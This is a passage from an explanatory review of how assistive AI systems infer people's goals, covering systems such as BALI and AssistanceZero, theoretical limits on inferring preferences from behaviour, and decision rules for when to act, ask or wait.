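Ma and colleagues first tested the scoring by itself on multiple-choice questions. They rephrased each question's five answers four ways, which gave 20 possible goals. An 8-billion-parameter model picked a rephrasing of the right answer 94.4 percent of the time, and 93.2 percent when the list also included the "Unspecified Goal". The test is fairly easy because the model mainly has to recognise a paraphrase, and the right answer is always on the list.

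The full GOOD system shopped for groceries for ten simulated users and controlled a simulated household robot for five more, all played by a language model. Ma and colleagues compared it with a version that kept no goals and acted only on the conversation. Human raters saw no significant difference between the two in either setting. A language model judge preferred GOOD for the groceries, but not for the robot. GOOD did significantly better than a version that kept a list of goals but asked the model which was most likely instead of calculating it.

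The calculation seems worth doing if an assistant keeps a list, but these tests give little reason to think that keeping one leads to better actions. A list may be more useful for deciding when to ask, because without one the assistant has no belief whose uncertainty it can measure.

### BALI

The cook may say something vague and then start working. *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025) presents BALI (Bidirectional Action-Language Inference), which is designed for this case. For example, a person says "I want a sweet, healthy breakfast" and fetches oats and fruit. The robot rules out bacon from the words and uses the ingredients to narrow down "sweet", which leaves dishes such as fruit oatmeal and a parfait.

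The person and the robot take turns. After each of the person's actions, a language model summarizes everything so far in one sentence that covers the likely dish, the stage of cooking, the items in use and sensible next steps. This keeps the robot from overreacting to a single odd action. The model then updates a ranked list of possible goals, adding and removing goals as the evidence changes, and scores how well each one fits the person's words and actions.

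To choose its own action, the robot builds a tree of possible futures in which it and the person alternate. At each branching point, the language model discards actions that make no sense. A second model rates how relevant each remaining action is to each goal and each stated preference. Ghose and colleagues call these ratings *attractor fields*, because a goal such as "smoothie" pulls the robot towards the blender. The total score of an action *a* is

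S(a) = Σ w_g F_g(a) + Σ w_l F_l(a)

where F_g(a) is its relevance to goal g, F_l(a) is its relevance to preference l, and the w's are adjustable weights. The robot adds up the scores along each branch, takes the first action on the best one, and starts again after the person's next move. An action that suits several goals collects points from all of them, so the robot tends to fetch the fruit before it commits to warm milk.

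**When BALI asks.** Before planning, the robot checks whether to ask a question. It asks if

H(g) > C_q(t) log n

H(g) is the entropy of the robot's belief, n is the number of goals on its list, and C_q(t) is the interruption cost. This cost jumps to a maximum right after a question, then falls linearly to a minimum over a set period, so the robot doesn't ask twice in quick succession.

The entropy of a belief over n goals is at most log n, which it reaches when all the goals are equally likely. Dividing both sides by log n shows that C_q(t) is a threshold on entropy as a share of its maximum. In the earlier example, the helper's belief after it saw the yogurt was 0.12 for oatmeal, 0.53 for a parfait and 0.35 for a smoothie, which has 87 percent of the maximum entropy. If C_q(t) starts at 1 and falls to 0.5 over ten steps, the helper may ask again on the third step after its last question.

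The rule has some odd consequences. It treats two equally likely goals as being as uncertain as a hundred. It compares the cost of asking with the robot's total uncertainty, not with how much a particular answer would reduce it, so the robot can decide to ask before checking whether it has a useful question. It also ignores how bad a wrong action would be. If the list of goals leaves out lunch and the robot is therefore 96 percent sure of a parfait, its entropy is only 18 percent of the maximum and it will probably not ask.

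Once the robot decides to ask, it considers questions about preferences, ingredients and appliances. It works out what its belief would become after each possible answer, then picks the question that should reduce the entropy most on average. For example, "Do you want something warm or chilled?" separates oatmeal from the other two breakfasts. For simplicity, BALI treats all answers as equally likely. Under the belief above, "warm" has only a 12 percent chance, so the question should remove about 0.53 bits of uncertainty on average, but BALI's assumption gives 0.90 bits. The assumption therefore overrates questions whose most informative answer is unlikely.

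Ghose and colleagues ran 967 simulated cooking sessions. In each, a simulated person made one of 30 recipes, including pastas, stews, salads and smoothies, and stated two preferences that fitted it. The recipes took about 23 steps on average. The robot had all 30 recipes in the closed setting but didn't know them in the open setting. The table shows the average number of extra steps the robot caused and the percentage of the time its top guess was right.

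| Method | Extra steps, open | Top guess right, open | Extra steps, 30 known goals | Top guess right, 30 known goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small language model alone | 13.09 | 56.4% | 6.20 | 53.5% |
| Large language model alone | 11.40 | 45.4% | 6.21 | 51.2% |
| Actions only | 11.75 | 49.8% | 2.12 | – |
| GOOD | 13.44 | 56.7% | 4.98 | 49.1% |
| BALI, no questions | 4.90 | 57.5% | 1.92 | 62.5% |
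| BALI, questions, small model | 4.10 | 75.2% | 1.64 | 64.0% |
| BALI, questions, large model | 3.12 | 78.9% | – | – |
| BALI with known cooking sequences, no questions | – | – | 0.12 | 68.4% |
| BALI with known cooking sequences, questions | – | – | 0 | 95.0% |

In the open setting, BALI achieved most of its reduction in extra steps without asking questions. Its top guess without them was hardly better than GOOD's, but the right dish was among its top three 98 percent of the time, and planning for several dishes at once helped it avoid extra steps. Asking questions then helped it choose between those dishes. It asked an average of 1.94 questions per session in the open setting, compared with 1.23 in the closed setting for the version that also included many ways of cooking each recipe.

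Some of the open results are hard to reconcile. Ghose and colleagues report that BALI with questions made its last wrong guess within the first 6 to 7 percent of a session. That would make it right at least 93 percent of the time, but the table gives 75 to 79 percent. The number of extra steps seems to be the more reliable measure. Strangely, BALI with questions, using the small model, also guessed right more often when it didn't know the 30 recipes than when it did. Without questions, knowing the recipes helped, as expected.

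The goals were also open only in a limited sense. The robot didn't have a list of dishes, but the person was always cooking one of 30 ordinary ones that any language model could name. The simulated people never made mistakes or changed their minds. These tests show that BALI can infer familiar goals without a list, but they don't show how it would handle a goal that its language model would never generate.

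The real-world test had only three sessions, with members of the research group who hadn't worked on the project. They used mock ingredients and said their actions aloud so that the robot didn't have to recognise them. One person asked for "something quick" and began a smoothie, and the robot started blending before all the ingredients were in. Another wanted "something healthy", and the robot asked whether they would use the pan or the bowl. The person said "the bowl", and the robot correctly helped with a salad, though it also poured in some unwanted oil. The robot needed 12 to 14 seconds of computation at each step, which is slow for helping someone who is cooking.

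### Predicting the goal piece by piece

Some goals are too detailed for any list of sentences to cover. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) studied an assistant that helps someone build a house in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see the plan of the house. The building area has 1,100 positions, each either empty or filled with one of several kinds of block, and there are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

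The setup is an *assistance game*, a model in which the person and the assistant share one reward but only the person knows what it depends on. Here each correct block earns a point and each wrong one loses a point. If the assistant thinks a block has probability p of being right, placing it gains 2p − 1 points on average, which is positive only when p is above one half.

AssistanceZero uses a neural network to predict which block belongs at each position, rather than listing whole houses. The network also predicts what the person will do next. Both predictions use everything that has happened so far. The assistant then searches over possible sequences of actions, as the chess and Go program AlphaZero does, using the predictions in place of the goal and the person's future actions, which it can't see. Predicting each position separately makes the enormous number of possible goals manageable,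 but it can't represent patterns across positions, such as walls that will be either all stone or all wood. The assistant has to see a wall block or two before it can predict the rest.

Separating prediction from action helped. Laidlaw and colleagues also tried PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning method that had to learn both at once from the score. Early in training, most of the blocks it placed were wrong and lost points, so it learned to build almost nothing. In simulation, AssistanceZero built about 27 percent of the house and cut the simulated person's building actions from 200 to 158. Its search was useful mostly during training, and the trained network did just as well without it.

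How helpful the assistant was also depended heavily on the simulated person used to train it. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses and compared several models with what they did. Models that simply pursued the goal, including one close to noisy rationality, predicted people's actions badly. One of these models finished 79 percent of a house in three minutes, while real people finished 25 percent. Assistants trained with these models were the least helpful. The best assistants were trained with a model that imitated the recordings and also planned ahead. This is a problem for much of the work on goal inference, which relies on noisy rationality because it is convenient.

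In the final test, 16 people each built a house alone, with AssistanceZero, with an assistant trained to imitate a human helper, and with an expert human helper. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone, and rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for the imitator and 4.0 for the human. They particularly liked how it responded to corrections. If it built the walls too high and the person broke one block, it would break the other extra blocks.

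The task was less open than the figure of 10⁴⁰⁰ suggests. The test houses were new to the assistant, but they came from the same collection as the training houses, and it had learned what such houses look like. The assistant might do much worse with someone who wanted to build a ship. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) applies the assistance game to language-model agents, with goals in plain language.

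### Helping without settling on a goal

Some help requires knowing very little about the goal. In Laidlaw and colleagues' game, once the person has outlined the foundation, the assistant can dig it out without knowing anything about the roof. It needs to know more about the goal to help with the final decorations.

In *NOPA*, Puig, Shu and colleagues (2023) built a helper for simulated homes. A neural network proposes goals, inverse planning filters them, and the helper looks for intermediate steps that would be valuable under many of the remaining goals. If someone might be setting the table for two or for four, they will need at least two plates, so the helper can start with those and watch what the person does next.

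This works as long as the possible goals share steps. After that, the helper has to wait, ask or guess, and the remaining steps may be the ones where help would have saved the most time. The approach can also fail when the helper hasn't considered the person's actual goal. For example, rinsing the fruit is a nuisance to someone who is clearing out the cupboard and wants to put the fruit away dry.

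An assistant can also ignore goals and try to increase what the person is able to do, as Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) propose in *AvE: Assistance via Empowerment*. *Empowerment* measures how much influence a person's actions have over what happens next. If each action has only one possible result, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different situations the person could reach in a given number of steps. Suppose a heavy box blocks a cupboard and the cook can reach only four situations, which is 2 bits of empowerment. If the helper moves the box and the cook can now reach eight, empowerment rises to 3 bits. The helper doesn't need to know what the cook wants to make for breakfast to do this.

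Empowerment takes a lot of computation in realistic settings, so Du and colleagues also devised a substitute that takes less, based on how widely the outcomes of random actions spread. They used it in a study where people steered a simulated lunar lander with the computer's help. A lander that stays upright and under control can still go anywhere, so in that task keeping options open is nearly the same as helping the person.

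In a kitchen, keeping a person's options open often conflicts with helping them reach their goal. Pouring the milk over the oats rules out the parfait, so an assistant designed only to maximize options would never pour it, even if the person was holding out the bowl. It would also treat access to ten cupboards as useful even if the person had no interest in them. Empowerment suits the early part of a task, or a person who is stuck, better than the final steps, which nearly always close off alternatives.

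### Goals from records of computer use

Researchers have started using language models to infer people's goals from records of what they do on screen. The possible goals cannot be listed here either, so the model describes the goal in a sentence, such as "order a latte without ice".

Recordings of people carrying out instructions on websites and phones provide training data for inferring goals. In *Small Models, Big Results*, Cohen, Halpern and colleagues (2025) give a model the recorded actions and ask for the instruction. Their system, developed at Google, is meant for models small enough to run on a phone. One model summarises each screen and action, and a second turns the summaries into a goal. The first model kept speculating about what the user wanted, so they gave it a separate field for speculation and discarded that field. A more serious problem was that the second model invented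 details. It had learned to do this from training examples whose goals included details missing from the summaries, so they removed those details before training. The small model then beat a much larger one, Gemini 1.5 Pro, on website tasks and was about level with it on phone tasks.

Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Act2Intention*, study continuous phone use, where nobody marks where one goal ends and the next begins. They used logs from 90 people, who wrote down what they were doing when they switched apps, and a larger number of generated examples. After training, two small models divided the test sequences by goal perfectly, but their descriptions of the goals scored only about 0.5 for similarity in meaning to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. Most of the weak descriptions were too general or left out details. The perfect division is less impressive than it sounds, because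 the logs tied people's statements to app switches, and a model may have learned only that a new app usually means a new goal. The models tested without this training, such as GPT-4o, are also old by now, so their poor scores are weak evidence about current models.

A missing detail can make an assistant a nuisance instead of a help. If it knows that someone is ordering coffee, but not that they want it without ice, it still can't place the order.

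Other systems try to learn about the person more broadly. *Creating General User Models from Computer Use* (2025) describes one that turns screenshots into statements about the user, each with a level of confidence, which an assistant can act on. For example, it might infer from a chat with a friend that the user is preparing for a wedding. Sapkota, Shaikh and colleagues (2026) go further in *What Are You Really Trying to Do?* and infer people's long-term aims, such as building a career outside their studies. In their study, 14 people answered some questions about their lives, and the system, Tempo, then monitored their computer use for a week. The participants rated 80 percent of its conclusions as at least somewhat accurate.

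A much simpler version, without the answers or the step-by-step analysis, scored 79 percent, so accuracy in this sense seems easy to reach. The answers helped Tempo draw conclusions that reflected the person's priorities and not just what they had done. The share of conclusions that people rated positively on this rose from 73 to 87 percent. But the answers also led Tempo to make confident mistakes, such as concluding that one participant was about to become a software engineer, which the participant had to correct.

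Sapkota and colleagues let people edit what Tempo inferred, and they argue that more data or better models can't always settle which goal is right. Someone looking at homes in another city may want stability for a growing family or to leave a place where they no longer feel they belong. Much smaller goals have the same problem. Cohen and colleagues mention a user who may have picked a flight for its price or for its departure time. They also cite earlier work in which two people's descriptions of the goal behind recorded actions matched in only 80 percent of cases on websites and 76 percent on phones.

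## Why the same actions fit many different goals

In the breakfast table, oatmeal went from the most likely goal to the least likely when the cook reached for the yogurt. That conclusion assumes that someone who wants oatmeal rarely reaches for yogurt. But a half-asleep cook might take out the yogurt from habit before starting on the oatmeal.

Suppose the cook behaves as before on attentive mornings, but on absent-minded mornings takes the yogurt with probability 0.88 whatever they want. If half of all mornings are absent-minded, the posterior after the cook takes the yogurt is 0.36 for oatmeal, 0.38 for a parfait and 0.26 for a smoothie. If nine in ten are, oatmeal is again the most likely goal, at 0.48. The helper therefore needs to know how often the cook is absent-minded before it can interpret the yogurt, and it can't simply read that off the cook's behaviour, because recognising a mistake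 requires knowing the goal.

### Goals and ways of choosing

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) formalised this difficulty as a theorem in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They model a person as a *reward function* R, which scores outcomes by how much the person wants them, and a *planner* p, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how the person chooses, including foresight, habits and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

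They give the observer a huge advantage by assuming that it already knows what the person would do in every possible situation. It still can't recover R. For any reward function whatsoever, some planner turns it into exactly the behaviour observed. At least four kinds of cook would take the yogurt:

| What the cook wants | How the cook chooses |
|---|---|
| A parfait | Takes the steps that lead to it |
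| Anything but a parfait | Reliably takes the steps that defeat their own wishes |
| Nothing in particular | Follows a fixed routine that includes yogurt |
| Oatmeal | Starts absent-mindedly with the wrong ingredient |

The absent-minded cook will probably put the yogurt back at some point. The other three need never differ, however long the helper watches.

The noisy-rationality formula allows for the perverse cook because it contains β and Q only as a product, so reversing the sign of both leaves every probability unchanged. The programs in the earlier sections that use this formula all assume that β is not negative, which rules out the perverse cook before any evidence comes in.

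An assistant that knows nothing about the planner also has no safe option, because whatever it does, there is some reward function under which its loss is at least half the maximum possible.

Preferring the simplest explanation can't separate what someone wants from the exact opposite, even though a cook who sabotages every breakfast sounds far-fetched. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to regenerate all of the person's behaviour, so no pair can be much simpler than the behaviour. The routine-following cook comes very close to that minimum, because the planner is just a copy of the behaviour and the reward is zero everywhere. The perverse version of any pair needs only two extra minus signs, so its program is barely longer.

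The true pair is probably longer than the routine, because it has to specify what the person wants and where and how badly they fall short of it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. The effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of a person would have to include details like that for every bias. They argue that the true pair is longer but label this a conjecture because they haven't proved it. The result about opposites doesn't depend on the conjecture, though that result does assume a programming language in which reversing a sign is a short operation.

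They also give a more believable example, in which nobody acts perversely. Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. If she wants money and judges her chances by the cards, she calls because she will probably win. If she wants to lose to flatter Bob, whom she is attracted to, and judges her chances by how confident he seems, she calls because she will probably lose. The two goals are exact opposites in this hand, and the two Alices otherwise differ only in how they judge Bob's cards. Watching her play when she knows Bob's cards would show which goal she has, provided the observer assumes that she then acts sensibly.

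People make judgments like this all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* about what others tend to want and what counts as a sensible choice, which they can't have learned from observation alone. A designer can easily give a kitchen helper the assumption that cooks don't usually ruin their own breakfast on purpose. It is harder to write an assumption that settles whether someone who eats ice cream at midnight is getting what they want or failing to stop themselves.

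### When the person chooses perfectly

*Inverse reinforcement learning* is the search for a reward function that explains someone's behaviour, usually assuming that they choose well or nearly well. Even when that assumption is true, more than one reward function fits the behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) set out the problem formally in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* and already treated this ambiguity as a key issue. The Gradient's *Learning from humans* points out that a reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good.

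More data doesn't remove the ambiguity. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much of it remains for several kinds of data, even in unlimited amounts. One change to the reward that never shows up in behaviour is *potential shaping*:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Here s is the situation before action a, and s′ is the situation after it. Φ is any score for situations, and γ (gamma), the discount rate, sets how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. The person gets a bonus for entering a situation and loses it on leaving. For example, a reward function could give the cook ten points for holding yogurt and take them away when the yogurt leaves their hand, and the cook would behave as before.

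This ambiguity is harmless until something in the kitchen changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a trivial reward function that always fits, the logarithm of how often the person takes each action. If the cook takes yogurt 88 percent of the time and boils water otherwise, yogurt scores −0.13 and water −2.12, and a noisily rational person with those rewards would take each action exactly as often as the cook does. Now suppose all the parfait glasses are in the dishwasher. A cook who wants a parfait may leave the yogurt in the fridge, but the trivial reward function predicts that they will take it as often as before.

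The observer can therefore also learn more by watching the person in a different kitchen. If it sees the person in two environments where actions have sufficiently different consequences, it can identify the reward function up to a constant, but only if it has the right model of how the person plans. Without that model, it still can't distinguish the perverse cook from the parfait lover, because they would act the same way in the second kitchen too.

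### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No assistant will have exactly the right planner, and even a small error in the planner can lead to a large error in the inferred goal. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, proved that if the assistant's value for γ is wrong by any amount, the inferred reward function can be off by about 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they consider very large. A tiny error about what the person's actions lead to can have the same effect.

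Potential shaping adds bonuses that cancel out only at a particular discount factor, γ. If the assistant assumes γ is 0.99 when it is really 0.98, a bonus of 10,000 points that cancels out at one value leaves 100 points at the other. The bonus can be as large as you like, so the leftover can outweigh whatever the person really cares about.

Reward functions with enormous bonuses that almost cancel are strange, and the list of three breakfasts doesn't contain any. Skalse and Abate accept that excluding them might avoid the problem, as long as the true reward function stays in. They also note that a wrong β does no harm in their setting, because it only rescales the rewards. But their observer knows exactly how often the person takes each action. When an observer has seen the person choose yogurt only once, β still makes a big difference to the observer's belief about the goal, as in the breakfast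 example.

*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reaches a more optimistic conclusion. It also found that small errors in the model of a person can be disastrous, but only by constructing a person whose oddities fall on exactly the actions the assistant observed. Under a smoothness condition called strong log-concavity, the paper proved that the expected squared error in the reward is at most a constant times the error in the model, so improving the model lowers this limit. Roughly, the condition means that if you already prefer chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding will never make you switch to vanilla.

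Hong and colleagues tested this on a lunar lander game with ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The inferred goal became steadily more accurate as the assumed model of the player moved from near-perfect play towards how these people actually played. But the goal in this game was a single number, the position of the landing pad, which is about as easy as the problem gets. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and colleagues assume a unique best-fitting reward function and never establish when the smoothness condition holds. Hong and colleagues do give a simple navigation problem where the condition fails. The two papers don't really contradict each other, since Skalse and Abate are concerned with guarantees and Hong and colleagues with typical cases. An assistant choosing among a few ordinary goals is closer to the typical case.

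An assistant can misread a person's goal because of ordinary mistakes about how people make decisions. Someone who looks only a few steps ahead may walk to a small reward nearby because they haven't noticed a bigger one further off. An assistant that assumes noisy rationality would infer that the small reward is worth nearly as much to them as the big one. Chan, Critch and Dragan simulated several kinds of irrationality in *Human irrationality* (2021) and found that using the wrong model of the person hurt reward inference much more than the irrationality did. With the right model, irrationality sometimes made the reward easier to infer.

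The assistant can also be wrong about the options the person had. If the milk is hidden behind the juice, taking the yogurt may only mean that the cook didn't see the milk. In a shopping example from *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021), a shopper who can't judge the cheaper package on its merits buys the flashy one. A robot that doesn't realise this infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging. In the most extreme case, the robot infers the opposite of what the person wants.

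*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) models a person who repeatedly picks among options and learns from each success or failure, but may misjudge which occurred. Suppose an option works 60 percent of the time, but the person registers only 80 percent of the successes. They will behave exactly like an accurate person whose option works 48 percent of the time. Nobody who sees only the choices can tell the two apart, and in simulations the trained classifiers were right half the time, no better than chance.

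Biechy and colleagues also studied confirmation bias, where the person dismisses failures of an option they already believe in. An observer can test for this by making the favourite option fail repeatedly, since an unbiased person gives up on it while a biased one carries on. Telling them apart took 16 to 27 rounds in simulation. Biechy and colleagues say this is far too disruptive for real use and that nobody should fabricate outcomes. I wouldn't call it a method for an assistant, but it shows that intervening can reveal things that watching may not.

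### Clear goals that are still hard to read

The actions of a sensible person with a definite goal can also be ambiguous, because different goals often share their early steps, as the parfait and the smoothie share the yogurt. In an example from *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026), the same push on a joystick could take a robot arm to a tissue or a cup. The goal usually becomes clear if the observer waits for the person's next actions.

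Waiting doesn't settle how broadly to describe the goal. The cook takes yogurt to make a parfait, and makes the parfait to get some protein before a run. Both descriptions are correct, and the difference matters only when something goes wrong. If the yogurt has gone off, a helper that knows only about the parfait looks for more yogurt, while one that knows the cook wants protein might boil an egg. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (2025) argues that people are more predictable because they value many things as means to others. Someone who wants to avoid the flu probably values a flu vaccination, even if nobody has seen them get one. Inferring the end from the means is harder, since people take yogurt for many reasons.

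The cook may also have several goals at once, such as making a parfait, packing a child's lunch, and using up the yogurt before it expires. If the helper's probabilities for these goals have to add up to one, evidence for the lunch counts against the parfait even when the cook wants to make both. Listing combinations of goals avoids this, but the list soon gets too long, as it did with the twelve chores.

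Actions also don't reveal limits that nothing has tested yet. A cook who is allergic to nuts and keeps none in the house behaves just like one who loves nuts and has run out. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains a formal version of this: an observer can learn nothing from behaviour about rewards in situations the person never reaches. Watching another hundred breakfasts in the same kitchen won't reveal the allergy. But a helper is quite likely to create the untested situation itself, for example by ordering granola with nuts in it.

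### Goals that do not exist yet

So far, the cook has always had a goal for the helper to find. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) distinguishes the problem of a preference that hasn't fully formed from that of a preference the person has failed to communicate. Psychologists have studied unformed preferences for decades, and their results raise doubts about what an assistant would be inferring.

The classic experiment took place at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas. Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, recounts how he and Sarah Lichtenstein offered gamblers pairs of bets like this one:

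| Bet | Chance of winning | Chance of losing |
|---|---|---|
| Safer bet | 11 in 12, wins 12 chips | 1 in 12, loses 24 chips |
| Long shot | 2 in 12, wins 79 chips | 10 in 12, loses 5 chips |

A safer bet and a long shot were each worth nine chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87 percent of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the long shot. People seem to focus on the chance of winning when they choose and on the amount when they set a price. Two economists ran a careful experiment to discredit the finding, but got the same reversals. Later studies eliminated the reversals in markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency.

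Slovic explains the gamblers' choices by arguing that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. He quotes a baseball umpire who said of balls and strikes, "They ain't nothing till I call them." He applies this to choices that are important, complex and perhaps unfamiliar, such as jobs, homes and surgery. Breakfast is a simpler choice, and most cooks probably know whether they want oatmeal. But many of the jobs that people give AI agents, like planning a trip or designing a website, are closer to Slovic's cases.

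A preference constructed this way may not last. Simon and colleagues (2008) found that people's preferences shifted while they were making a decision and drifted back within a week in one experiment and within 15 minutes in another. An assistant that stores such a preference as a fact about the user could soon be wrong.

It isn't obvious what a correct inference would be when a person hasn't decided. It could be a forecast of what they will choose, but the helper affects that choice. Putting the blender on the counter makes a smoothie more likely, so a helper judged on its forecasts could do well by nudging people towards whatever it had guessed. The correct inference could instead be whatever the person is glad of afterwards, but nobody can check that beforehand. A third possibility is to count something as a goal only if the person gives the same answer when asked in different ways. The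 gamblers don't, so it seems better to conclude that they have no settled preference than to pick one of their two answers.

*DiscoverLLM* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies this to language models. In its example, a user asks for an essay with a "unique tone" but can't say what kind. The user realises they want something restrained but personal only after rejecting one draft as too emotional and another as too distant. Kim and colleagues built simulated users whose preferences go from vague to specific, and who can express a specific preference only after the model has brought it up. They instructed two models to help these users discover what they wanted. One mostly asked questions that the users couldn't answer, and its score for uncovering preferences in a drawing task fell from 45.6 to 40.0 percent. The other offered concrete options, and its score in creative writing rose from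 35.2 to 39.0 percent.

The simulation partly guarantees this outcome because its users are designed to be unable to answer broad questions. Better evidence comes from a study in which 75 people doing writing tasks were more satisfied and finished sooner with a model trained on such simulations. Kim and colleagues also assume that people already have specific preferences that can be uncovered. If people instead form their goals from what the model shows them, the model has a good deal of influence over what they end up wanting.

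### What narrows the possibilities

Psychology can rule out many explanations, because real people aren't perfectly perverse and their biases follow patterns that researchers can measure and model. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) does this for biases in what people pay attention to. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) instead collects behaviour on tasks where the goal is already known and learns from it how goals relate to behaviour. In the kitchen, you could ask the cook to make oatmeal on twenty mornings and count how often they take out the yogurt first. That would supply the number missing from the start of this section, if the cook is as absent-minded on ordinary mornings as when following instructions.

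These methods don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, since someone still has to decide which goals count as known, though in practice this is often easy. The methods are weaker for goals where people disagree about what counts as a mistake. They also rely on a model of how preferences produce behaviour, and no such model will be complete. Skalse and Abate (2024) remark in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a complete one would answer many of the main questions in psychology and cognitive science.

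*Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proves that if two possible worlds would produce the same record of a person's behaviour but call for different actions, any method that uses only that record will be wrong at least half the time in one of them, however long the record is. A reliable statement from the person can show which world is the real one. For example, someone who says "I'm allergic to nuts" tells us why they avoid nuts, which we couldn't learn from watching them eat a hundred breakfasts.

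Asking people about their goals helps only if their answers are reliable. Talking is also behaviour, and the perverse cook would presumably lie about breakfast too. An assistant has to assume that people mostly mean what they say, which is much safer than assuming they mostly act in their own interest. But even sincere answers, like those the casino gamblers gave to both questions, can't report a goal the person hasn't formed or a bias they don't know they have.

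The last reply is that an assistant rarely needs to know the whole goal. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026) studies an observer watching someone who is still finding out what they like. The paper assumes only that the person's average loss from poor choices shrinks towards zero over time. Under that assumption, the observer can't reliably recover how much the person values each option, but can work out the best one almost as fast as the person does by assuming that the person's latest choice is their favourite.

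That is encouraging for an assistant that recommends films or makes the same coffee every day. But it depends on the person actually learning, and Biechy and colleagues showed that someone with confirmation bias can get stuck on a poor option permanently. Copying the person's last choice also doesn't help when the assistant has to do something the person has never done.

Much of the ambiguity about the cook's goal doesn't affect the next step, because a parfait needs a glass whether the cook wants protein or just likes yogurt.

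## Deciding whether to act, ask or wait

A helper that is 70 percent sure which breakfast the person wants can reasonably fetch a glass, but it shouldn't pour hot milk over the oats if it could ask first or learn more by watching.

Decision theory compares acting, asking and waiting on one scale. It assigns each outcome a number, its *utility*, that measures how good the outcome is for the person. The *expected utility* of an option is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The helper chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

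### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz worked this out for an assistant with a single service to offer, which the person either wants or doesn't. LookOut, the email scheduler, was in this position. If p is the probability that the person has the goal, then

EU(act) = p × u(act, goal) + (1 − p) × u(act, no goal)

EU(wait) = p × u(wait, goal) + (1 − p) × u(wait, no goal)

Plotted against p, both are straight lines. Waiting is better when p is 0 and acting is better when p is 1, so the lines cross once, at

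p* = harm / (harm + benefit)

The harm of acting is how much worse it is than waiting if the person doesn't have the goal, and the benefit is how much better it is if they do. Suppose starting on a parfait is worth +1 if the cook wants one and −1 if not, and waiting is worth 0. Harm and benefit are equal, so the helper should start once p, the probability that the cook wants a parfait, is above 0.5. If a wrong start is worth −9 because it ruins the ingredients, the threshold rises to 0.9. If a wrong start is worth only −0.25, the threshold falls to 0.2, so the helper should sometimes start even though the cook probably doesn't want a parfait.

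The threshold also depends on the situation. An unwanted calendar window does more harm to someone who is concentrating on another task, which raises p*. It does less harm on a large screen, where it covers less of the person's work. Someone in a hurry loses more without help, which lowers p*.

Asking adds a third line to the graph. Suppose asking lowers the payoff by 0.1, the cook answers truthfully, and the helper acts on a yes and does nothing on a no. Asking is then worth p − 0.1, which is better than waiting when p is above 0.1 and better than acting when p is below 0.9, so the helper asks between those two thresholds. If mistakes become ten times as bad, the upper threshold moves to 0.99, but the lower one stays at 0.1 because neither asking nor waiting risks a mistake. If mistakes are only as bad as before but asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the helper never asks.

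LookOut came with default utilities. Users could change these or set the two thresholds directly. Horvitz points out that a directly chosen threshold still implies some set of utilities. In the example above, a user who sets the threshold for acting without asking at 90 percent is treating a wrong action as ten times as bad as a question.

### What an answer is worth

When there are several possible goals, the helper also has to choose which one to act on. After the cook takes the yogurt, the probabilities are 0.12 for oatmeal, 0.53 for a parfait and 0.35 for a smoothie. Helping with the right breakfast is still worth +1 and helping with the wrong one −1. Acting on the best guess, a parfait, is worth 0.53 − 0.47, or 0.06, which is hardly better than doing nothing. If the helper asks and gets a reliable answer, it will always help with the right breakfast, for a value of 1. The answer adds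 0.94, so almost any question is worth asking.

If the helper were 95 percent sure the goal was a parfait, acting would be worth 0.90 and a reliable answer would add only 0.10. The disruption of making someone put down a knife and think about the question could easily outweigh that gain.

People also mishear questions and misspeak. If the answer is wrong one time in five, asking is worth 0.8 − 0.2, or 0.6, before subtracting the penalty for asking. That is still far better than 0.06. But a helper that is 95 percent sure the cook wants a parfait should ignore such an answer. Even if the cook says "smoothie", the probability of a parfait only falls to about 0.81 (if wrong answers are split evenly between the other two breakfasts). No answer would change what the helper does, so asking is pointless. Following the answer anyway would lower the helper's expected utility from 0.90 to 0.60.

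The general formula compares the best the helper can do before and after an answer:

V(b) = the highest expected utility of any action under belief b

VoI(q) = Σ P(y) V(b_y) − V(b)

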